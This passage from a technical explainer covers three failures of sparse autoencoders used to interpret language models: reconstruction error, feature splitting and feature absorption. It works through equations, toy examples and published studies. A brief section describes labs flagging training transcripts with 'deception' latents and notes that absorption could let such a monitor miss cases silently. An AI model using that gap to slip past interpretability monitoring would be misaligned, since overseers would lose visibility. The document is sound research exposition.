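# Three known failures of sparse autoencoders: unexplained variance, feature splitting and feature absorption

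## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what does a label on a latent assume?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to make those states readable. A language model handles text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries latents and label each one in plain words, such as "Arabic script" or "deception", based on the texts that switch it on.

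Researchers then use the labels to describe what happens inside the model, but the labels mislead in three known ways. Latents change when the dictionary grows (feature splitting). A latent can fail to activate on cases that its label covers (feature absorption). And the latents leave out part of every activation (the SAE error, or "dark matter").

### From neurons to latents

Single neurons are an obvious place to look for meaning in a network, but for a long time they proved hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper's proposed explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input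 that the model itself represents. Each feature is represented by a direction, which is a particular mix of many neurons, rather than by a single neuron. With more directions than neurons, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another a little. This does little harm as long as few features are present at once. Most features are rare, and two rare features, such as Korean text and web requests, seldom occur together.

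The same rarity may let an SAE recover the features' strengths. In general, 512 numbers don't uniquely determine the strengths of several thousand features, but they may if only a handful of those strengths are nonzero.

Some researchers now dispute this diagnosis. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, argues that the well-known unreadable neurons of an early image model came from faults in its architecture and from weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a modern language model. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model can tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. If they are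 right, the case for using SAEs is weaker than it looked in 2023. The three failures would remain, because they concern what an SAE does to an activation, regardless of how the activation got its shape.

### The equations, and a small example

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a value for every latent. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*:

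f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc holds a set of weights for each latent, b_enc holds an offset for each, and σ is a function that turns negative (and in some versions merely small) results into zero. A latent fires on a token when its value comes out above zero. The decoder then builds x̂, a reconstruction of the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, so the reconstruction is just a weighted sum: the value of each firing latent times its direction, plus a constant. A latent is therefore a pair, an encoder direction that settles when it fires and a decoder direction that settles what it adds. Training adjusts both to make the following loss small:

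L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The function S penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. (Some versions add a further term to revive latents that have stopped firing.)

There are three common ways of enforcing sparsity. The L1 method sets S to the sum of the latent values. This sum replaces the number of firing latents because it gives training a gradient to follow, but penalising it also shrinks the latent values. TopK uses no penalty and keeps only the k largest values on each token. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets any value below it to zero, and penalises the number of latents that still fire.

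The width of an SAE, or its dictionary size, is the number of latents it has. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied language model, at widths from 768 to 98,304. Across that range, the average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. A wider SAE can describe each token better with about the same number of latents because it has more specialised latents to choose from.

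A toy case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the activation for some token in a French recipe is (1.3, 3.3, 2.4). The dictionary has a latent for French text with decoder direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), a latent for recipes with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), a latent for legal language with direction (1, 0, 0), and some others. The encoder gives French a value of 3, recipes a value of 2 and everything else zero. Leaving out the constant, the decoder adds up:

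3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 3.4, 2.4)

The reconstruction is close to the activation. The difference, (0.1, −0.1, 0), is the SAE error on this token, and its squared length is 0.02. Two latents fired and their values sum to 5, so with an L1 penalty and λ = 0.01, the loss is 0.02 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.07.

Encoding is harder than decoding here because the directions overlap. The overlap (dot product) between the activation and the French direction is 3.9 rather than 3, because the recipe direction points partly the same way. The overlap with the legal direction is 1.3, although there is no legal content. The encoder's weights and offsets have to subtract the excess in both cases.

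A single latent for French recipes could replace the French latent and the recipe latent, with its direction along their sum. At a value of about 4.33, it gives exactly the same reconstruction, and the penalty drops from 0.05 to 0.043, so the loss is lower. The loss does not depend on whether the model itself keeps French and recipes separate.

Most of the trouble with SAEs arises because the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, but not a match with the model's own features. It could hardly reward such a match, since nobody has a list of those features. As Bricken and colleagues point out, the loss also does not measure a latent's effect on the model's output. They also trained an SAE on a copy of their model with randomly shuffled weights. It still produced latents, many of them for single tokens and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts. They read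 the contrast with the original model's latents as a sign that the properly trained model has a richer structure, which seems fair. But an SAE evidently produces latents whatever activations it is trained on. Much of the literature, including their paper, calls these latents "features". Using "latent" for the unit of the SAE and "feature" for the property that the model represents leaves open whether the two coincide.

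### How a latent gets its label

To label a latent, a person reads the texts on which it fires most strongly and writes down what they have in common. When there are thousands or millions of latents, a language model does this instead. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the protocol of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives excerpts that mark the token where the latent fires and writes a description. It then receives the description with new excerpts, some on which the latent fires and some random ones on which it does not, and predicts which ones make the latent fire.

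Many neurons appear to have a single meaning in the examples that activate them most strongly, but turn out to mix several meanings at weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore had a human rater judge samples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median sample from a latent scored 12, which indicates a confident and specific interpretation.

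Another check, ablation, tests a latent's effects by setting it to zero, running the rest of the model and measuring how the output changes. When the same researchers did this to a latent labelled "Arabic script", the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens, as expected from the label.

That latent shows what the checks leave out. Its precision, the share of its firings that fit its label, is high, at least for the strong firings, which matter most. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. The figure is 98% where it fires strongly and 25% where it barely fires. Its recall, the share of the cases under the label on which it fires, has gaps. In a handful of random examples it missed the Arabic prefix for "the" five times, and another Arabic latent fired each time. The researchers could notice this because a simple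 program can identify Arabic script by its character codes, but no such program exists for a concept like "deception".

Reading top examples cannot reveal this kind of gap, because they include only text that activated the latent. The scoring step does include texts on which the latent does not activate, but it draws them at random, and random text seldom fits a specific label. Arabic makes up about 0.13% of the tokens in that training data, so a latent labelled "Arabic" could miss half of all Arabic text and its score would barely drop.

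To measure a latent's recall, researchers have to collect cases that fit its label, whether or not the latent fires on them. They usually compare the latent with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the raw activations with labelled examples. If the probe identifies a case on which the latent does not fire, the activation contained the information and the latent missed it. Artificial data allow a more direct comparison. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from 16,384 known features and computes each latent's precision and recall against the feature it matches best.

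Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for missed cases in a real model without relying on a label. They gave a language model fifteen excerpts on which a latent fires, had it write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts made the latent fire. In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, 1,347 of the latents they tested had scored 0.9 or better on automated labelling. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations do not seem to explain these failures. Human raters, who did not know which texts were which, judged 79% of the texts on which a latent had failed to fire indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

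The six percent figure may understate the problem. Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare latents and those that stop firing on shortened excerpts, which removed nearly four fifths of their sample. They also tested each latent only on texts closely related to ones on which it already fires, while a label such as "harmful requests" covers every harmful request.

### What the label takes for granted

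Laboratories act on these labels. In its April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described choosing latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It flagged training transcripts on which one of these latents fired unusually strongly, then sent them for automated sorting and human review. By September, the corresponding analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 instead used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description. The method comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

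Someone who draws conclusions about a model from a latent labeled "deception" assumes, first, that an SAE of another width would also contain that latent. The researcher chooses the width, so a finding that appears only at some widths describes the dictionary rather than the model. Feature splitting breaks this assumption. For example, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters) splits into three narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width yields a unique and complete list of indivisible units.

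Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report a more hopeful result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, and found that many latents in the small SAEs recurred in all the larger ones. Leask and colleagues also found close counterparts for many latents across widths, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Only some latents are stable across widths, and a reader cannot tell which from the labels alone.

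The reader also assumes that the latent fires wherever its label applies, so if it doesn't fire, the labeled feature must be absent. Feature absorption breaks this assumption. For example, a latent for words that start with S doesn't fire on some of those words because a more specific latent fires instead. A monitoring scheme that flags inputs only when a latent fires would miss these cases and keep no record of them.

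The dictionary also has to cover what the model represents. Otherwise, a search through the labels for a concept can find nothing even though the model represents it. The SAE error breaks this assumption, and its effect is substantial. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with their main SAE's reconstructions, the damage to the model's predictions was 21% of what deleting the layer's output would have caused.

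## Why do latents split when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting after training SAEs of increasing width on their one-layer model with 512 neurons. The SAE with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more.

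One of the three latents fired mostly on letters and another on digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. The researchers traced this to the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token seldom comes before another digit.

The remaining latent followed no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. Following this clue, the researchers decoded the strings on which the latent fired most and found stretches of readable ASCII text. The top examples for the letter and digit latents contained no such text when decoded. This is a point in favour of wide dictionaries, because nobody had been looking for the distinction.

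When the researchers followed three latents for technical prose through wider SAEs, they saw latents merge as well as split, so the pattern was messier than the family tree that "splitting" suggests. The narrower latents did make more specific predictions. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose predicted words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a machine-learning version in a wider SAE predicted "dataset" and "classifier".

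Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features". On this view, the model stores similar features in nearly the same direction because they have similar effects on its predictions. A narrow SAE has too few latents to separate them, so it represents each cluster with a single, less specific latent. The exact width would then matter little, since a narrow dictionary would summarise a wide one.

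One of the researchers' wider SAEs had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts, and they were less sure how to interpret these. The model might have a feature for "the" in physics, or it might represent "the" and physics separately, with the sparsity penalty causing the SAE to combine them in one latent. The researchers thought the model probably does have some combined features. If it represented the two separately, its prediction would just add words that follow "the" to words common in physics, while a dedicated feature can predict physics nouns more precisely.

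### How sparsity produces combinations

An example from Leask and colleagues illustrates the argument that the SAE fuses features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. An SAE with six latents can give each feature its own latent, so a blue square makes two fire. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each coloured shape, so only one fires.

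A dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes and a larger one with a latent for each combination both reconstruct the activation perfectly. The larger one has the lower loss, whether the penalty is on the sum of the latents' values or on the number that fire, just as a single latent for French recipes did in the toy case. But ten colours and ten shapes take 100 latents in combination and only 20 separately, so latents for combinations should become more common as the dictionary grows.

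This is feature composition, in which one latent stands for a combination of features that could each have had its own latent. The larger dictionary no longer has a latent for blue alone. In a comparison of the two SAEs, "blue" and "square" each seem to have split into three latents, and "blue square" comes from both, which would explain why latents merge.

How far can this go? Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and a perfect encoder. Suppose two latents with directions d₁ and d₂ fire on an activation with values a and b. Together they contribute the vector a·d₁ + b·d₂, whose length is less than a + b unless the directions coincide. A new latent pointing along that vector does the same job for a smaller penalty. If latents are in unlimited supply, the same step pays off for every activation, until each has a latent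 to itself. (Activations that lie in the same direction from the SAE's constant term can share one.)

This result counts against the conjecture about true features because, at least under an L1 penalty, an unlimited dictionary more closely resembles a list of the training data than a list of true features. However, the proof requires far more latents than anyone would train, and Dorrell did not analyse particular encoders such as TopK or JumpReLU.

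He also derived a condition that explains why a general base64 latent tends not to remain alongside a latent for ASCII text in base64. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. To check the condition, we take one latent's values wherever another is inactive, subtract the first latent's overall average, and rescale so that its lowest value becomes −1. In an optimal dictionary, the range of these numbers has to include minus the cosine similarity of the two latents' directions. For example, a "labrador" latent is inactive wherever a "dog" latent is, so the range shrinks to the single number −1. The cosine similarity then has to be 1, which makes the two latents identical.

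Splitting a "dog" latent into breed latents removes the conflict, because the breed latents never fire together. So if a wide SAE has no general latent for a concept, the model may still have a general feature for it. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violation of the condition, so real SAEs seem to satisfy it.

Latents can split even when the features behind the data have no finer structure. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describes such a case, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The survey also found no study establishing that the latents of a split reported in GPT-2 Small play distinct causal roles in the model.

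### Taking a wide dictionary apart

Leask and colleagues tested real SAEs for composition, starting with a method they call stitching. They added a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the narrower SAE lacked, and they called it a novel latent. If the error rose, the narrower SAE already had that information, and adding the latent duplicated it. They called this a reconstruction latent, and it should replace its counterparts in the narrower SAE, not be added to them.

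Testing every combination would take too much compute, so they classified latents by cosine similarity. In their eight GPT-2 SAEs, a latent counted as novel if its decoder direction's cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the narrower SAE was below 0.7. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a cutoff of 0.4 worked.

The SAE with 1,536 latents, for example, has one for the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the SAE with 768 have a similarity of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent fires, the narrower SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the wider one. Adding all the novel latents to the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%. A narrow dictionary is therefore more than a blurred version of a wide one, because it also misses things altogether. (Features that no dictionary has yet captured are a separate problem.)

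The researchers could move step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping in reconstruction latents. The swaps almost always lowered L0, as expected if the wider SAE describes the same content more sparsely. Some of the swapped-in latents were close to several latents in the narrower SAE, which suggests that they combine those latents.

The boundary between the groups is rough, so some "novel" latents may well be compositions. An equal mixture of two directions at right angles has a similarity of 0.707 with each, just above the cutoff. An equal mixture of three such directions has a similarity of only 0.577 with each, so it would count as novel even though it adds no new direction.

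If some latents in wide SAEs are compositions of simpler features, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which fired for each direction. It decomposed the direction for "Einstein" into latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

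The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. To test whether the parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. But the wrong options were random latents, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

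The parts found by the meta-SAE also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE lost little accuracy. Much of the wide dictionary can therefore be rebuilt from a narrow one.

That still doesn't settle whether the model itself represents Einstein as a combination of other features. The unexplained 45% could be noise, or it could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model with a genuine Einstein feature might also store it close to its features for scientists and Germany, because they make similar words more likely. The conjecture about true features predicts much the same geometry. The evidence is also narrow. The meta-SAE covers only GPT-2 Small, stitching adds only Gemma 2 2B, and neither test includes the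 very large SAEs that labs have trained.

### Counting splits with probes

Splitting can also be measured within a single SAE by starting from a known concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. They tested for it with k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that use only k latents. To choose the latents, they trained a probe on all of them with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, then kept the k latents with the largest weights. They scored each k-sparse probe by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

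In one of the publicly released Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with an uppercase "L". A probe that uses both latents does clearly better than a probe that uses only one. For the letter N, a second latent barely improves the probe. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever one more latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose after looking at cases where the increase was between 0.05 and 0.1.

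This test is sensitive. Suppose a latent never fires wrongly and catches 94% of the cases. Its F1 is 2 × 0.94 / 1.94, or about 0.97, so adding a second latent that catches the other 6% raises F1 just enough to count as a split.

Chanin and colleagues do not consider such splits necessarily harmful. Both "L" latents are easy to find, and whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the task. Absorption is a related failure that is harmful, because the cases the original latent misses are picked up by latents whose labels don't mention the feature. Chanin and colleagues also found more splitting in sparser SAEs, which is consistent with the view that sparsity causes it. But their method needs labelled examples, so it would not have found the latent for ASCII text in base64.

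### Quantities that vary continuously

Unlike the letters and colours in the examples above, some properties vary continuously. A model may represent such a property as a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space where each position represents a value. Bricken and colleagues suggested that manifolds might be why latents keep splitting, since no finite set of directions describes a curve exactly.

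Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a clear example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines at the right place, the model tracks the number of characters in the current line. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, the researchers found ten for this count. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and usually two fire at a time. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Changing the activation within those six dimensions changed the model's line breaks.

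The latents divide the curve between them, so counting latents would give ten features where the model represents one quantity. However, similar latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, so the division isn't arbitrary.

An SAE might use most of its latents on common feature manifolds, leaving fewer for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and it levelled off only after they had added dozens.

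In their model of this trade-off, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its width N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents discovers only five times as many features. In one simulation with a single very common manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features.

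Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, but their evidence suggests that they probably don't. On a circle, all points are the same distance from the centre. When they let that distance vary, as it does if a feature can be weak or strong, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. They also looked for clusters of nearly parallel latents in Gemma Scope SAEs and found few. In the SAE they examined more closely, each of the nearly parallel latents had a nearest neighbour that never fired.

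*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that real SAEs mix tiling with a more compact solution, in which a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold and fires together. In its experiments, SAEs cut some stretches of a manifold too finely and covered others several times over. Tiling also depends on the task. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports it in Gemma and Qwen models for quantities that can be computed from the token itself, but not for those that require combining information across positions.

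### When are two latents the same?

Every claim that a latent has split, merged or survived depends on a rule for matching latents between SAEs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures: whether the decoder directions are similar, whether the latents fire on the same inputs, and whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way. The paper proves that the first two can disagree completely.

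In an idealised split, three new latents replace a base64 latent. They keep its decoder direction and divide its inputs, each taking a third of its energy (the average of its squared values). Each new latent's decoder direction has a similarity of 1 with the old one's, but their firing patterns have a similarity of √(1/3), or about 0.58. The firing patterns of any two new latents have a similarity of 0, because the two never fire together.

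Real latents can also fire almost identically but have different effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs from two separately trained models and found a pair of latents for "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations. Their firing had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Both strongly raised the score of the full stop that comes next, and their other effects were apparently interference.

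Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with a graded one. Each latent receives a weight equal to its share of the SAE's energy, and an algorithm moves all the weight from one SAE to the other over the shortest total distance, treating latents that fire together as close. Two SAEs for a tiny model of children's stories each had a latent for words like "mom" and "dad". The algorithm moved 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, where it made up only 54.76% of the total. Perhaps the second latent represents a broader concept. The measured difference between the SAEs also depends on the text, and was slightly larger on stories about families than on stories about animals.

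Even SAEs of equal width, trained on the same activations, can learn different features when they start from different random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found this by pairing each latent with a unique counterpart in another SAE. The pairing rule may not matter much, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also tried matching each latent to the nearest latent in the other SAE, and the two rules gave nearly identical sets of matches.

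The share of latents that match between two SAEs depends more on the cutoff for counting a match and on how long the SAEs trained. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE of the same width, using a cutoff of 0.7. With a stricter cutoff of 0.9, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports about 20% at one layer after 200 million training activations. That share had risen during training, whereas the share for two SAEs that started from the same weights but saw the data in a different order had fallen to 30%.

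### Counting features, choosing a width and comparing SAEs

The number of latents in an SAE is a poor estimate of the number of features in the model. Composition and tiling raise the count, while a narrow dictionary omits features or merges them. A split still reflects a difference in the activations, because the encoder's only input is the activation. If a latent fires on base64-encoded ASCII text but not on other base64, the activation must contain something that distinguishes the two. Ablation can test whether the model uses that difference.

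No single dictionary width is best for every task. When Leask and colleagues used a single latent to predict known properties of texts, such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of width varied across datasets. When they removed latents to erase one concept while leaving others intact, wider SAEs generally did worse, though not at every increase in width. They recommend trying several widths and choosing one based on the task. Bricken and colleagues found it useful to combine widths, using a narrow SAE to find a broad category and a wider one to examine the distinctions within it.

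Comparisons between models need a baseline. Suppose an SAE for one model has a latent for deception and an SAE for another model has no matching latent. Before concluding that the models differ, a researcher should train a second SAE on the first model, with different random starting weights, and check whether the latent appears again.

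## Why does a latent stay silent where its label says it should fire?

One of the Gemma Scope SAEs, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent (number 6510) for words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues found it by looking for the latent whose encoder direction best matched a linear probe for that first letter. As a classifier for these words, it has an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most of them but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fires instead.

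Latent 1085 looks like a latent for a single word, but its decoder direction also contains some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. Since it fires about five times as strongly, it adds about as much of that direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 does.

To test whether the model uses this component, the researchers gave it a prompt that listed a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of "short". They ablated one latent at a time on that word and measured how much the score for S fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it had no significant effect. In this case of feature absorption,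 a latent whose label doesn't mention S carries the information that "short" starts with S.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption arises when one feature implies another. Call "starts with S" the parent feature, f₁, and "short" the child feature, f₂. The child never occurs without the parent. Suppose that the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and that each feature has strength 1 when present. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of SAEs with two latents, in which δ sets the degree of absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

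Parent latent: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁

Child latent: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

On "sand", the activation is f₁, so the parent latent has a value of 1 and the child latent a value of 0. On "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂. The parent latent's value drops to 1 − δ, the child latent's value is 1, and the decoder adds up:

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect whatever δ is, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one value over another. Let p₁₁ be the share of tokens with both features and p₁₀ the share with the parent alone. The average sum of the latent values is then:

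p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

In the toy model, the parent is present 25% of the time and the child 5%, so p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20. The sparsity penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption.

Part of this reduction in the penalty arises because the child latent's decoder direction gets longer as δ grows, and a longer direction needs a smaller latent value to contribute the same amount. SAE training often prevents this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. On "short", the child latent then needs a value of √(1 + δ²), and the penalty becomes p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀. This still falls as δ rises, reaching 0.05 × √2 + 0.20, or about 0.27, at full absorption. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares the two arrangements using directions of length 1 and finds that the penalty favours absorption.

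The proof compares only solutions that differ in δ, not all possible encoders and decoders, so it doesn't establish the global optimum. If there are only two features and all directions have length 1, the latent values on a token can't sum to less than the length of the vector they reconstruct, and full absorption reaches this minimum. But a real SAE can trade some reconstruction error for sparsity, and it has thousands of other features to represent.

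Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), training also produced absorption between those two, while the SAE still represented the other two perfectly. Only the parent latent's encoder had changed. Its decoder direction matched the parent feature exactly, so inspecting that direction alone would not reveal the absorption.

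Absorption can also be partial. In another toy model, where the parent feature's strength varied, the child latent added a nearly fixed amount of the parent direction, about 0.78, and the parent latent supplied the rest. When both features had strength 1, the parent latent's value was only 0.22. It fell to 0.12 at a parent strength of 0.90, and the latent was silent at 0.75. Absorption can occur even if the child sometimes appears without the parent. When this happened 5% of the time, the parent latent's value still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

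Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. It appeared in a toy BatchTopK SAE, a version of TopK that limits the average number of latents that fire per token across a batch. If one latent can represent what would otherwise take two, the SAE can fire a different latent instead of the second one and reconstruct the activation better.

Absorption leaves the reconstruction intact, so a good reconstruction score can't rule it out. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) make the related point in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that an average score of 0.99 is possible even when 5% of latents behave incorrectly, as long as the others compensate.

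### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure how often absorption occurs, Chanin and colleagues first use k-sparse probing to find the latent or latents for a letter, so that an ordinary split into upper and lower case doesn't count as absorption. They then collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are silent. For each of these words, they estimate the effect of ablating each latent. A word counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

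The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, and they expect any similarity cutoff between 0 and 0.05, or any lead between 0.5 and 3.0, to work about as well.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and SAEs trained for the paper on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate rose with width and with sparsity. A wider SAE has more latents for specific words, and training a sparser SAE rewards silencing the general latent more strongly.

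Choosing a higher L0 doesn't solve the problem. The first-letter latents in very sparse SAEs had high precision and low recall, while those in denser SAEs had low precision and high recall. The best L0 also varied by letter, and no SAE matched the linear probe.

The absorption rate probably understates the problem. It misses cases where several latents share the parent direction, and cases where the parent latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating latents on the word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues describe looser versions of the metric that replace ablation with a latent's share of the probe direction, allow several absorbing latents, or allow the parent latent to fire weakly.

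SAEBench includes an absorption test based on the same first-letter task, and the studies of remedies below use it. Its scores are hard to compare across studies. For BatchTopK SAEs of the same width on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, one study reports 0.49 at an L0 of 40 and another reports 0.19 at an L0 of 100, and the two studies used different training text. Scores also vary between models. At layer 20 and an L0 of 100, Jin and colleagues measured 0.147 for Llama-3-8B and 0.007 for Qwen3-8B, and they don't explain the difference.

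First letters are a convenient test because the correct answer is always known, but few people use SAEs to study spelling. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example which suggests that absorption also affects latents that track meaning. In an SAE with 300 latents for a small model trained on children's stories, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own latent. Nobody has measured an absorption rate for a concept like deception.

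*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses "absorption" in a different sense, in which child features such as apple, banana and pear collapse into a shared "fruit" direction and only the parent keeps its latent. Suppose k children are present, each with a distinctive part of size α, and every firing latent adds λ to the loss. Then k child latents add λk, while one parent latent adds λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The parent latent therefore gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

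### Matryoshka SAEs and feature hedging

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues order the latents and require several nested groups of them to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is the sum, over the chosen group sizes m:

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

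Suppose the latent for S is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest group can't represent the letter, and its reconstruction error rises. This removes the advantage of absorption. But if both latents are in the smallest group, every reconstruction includes both, and absorption has the same advantage as before.

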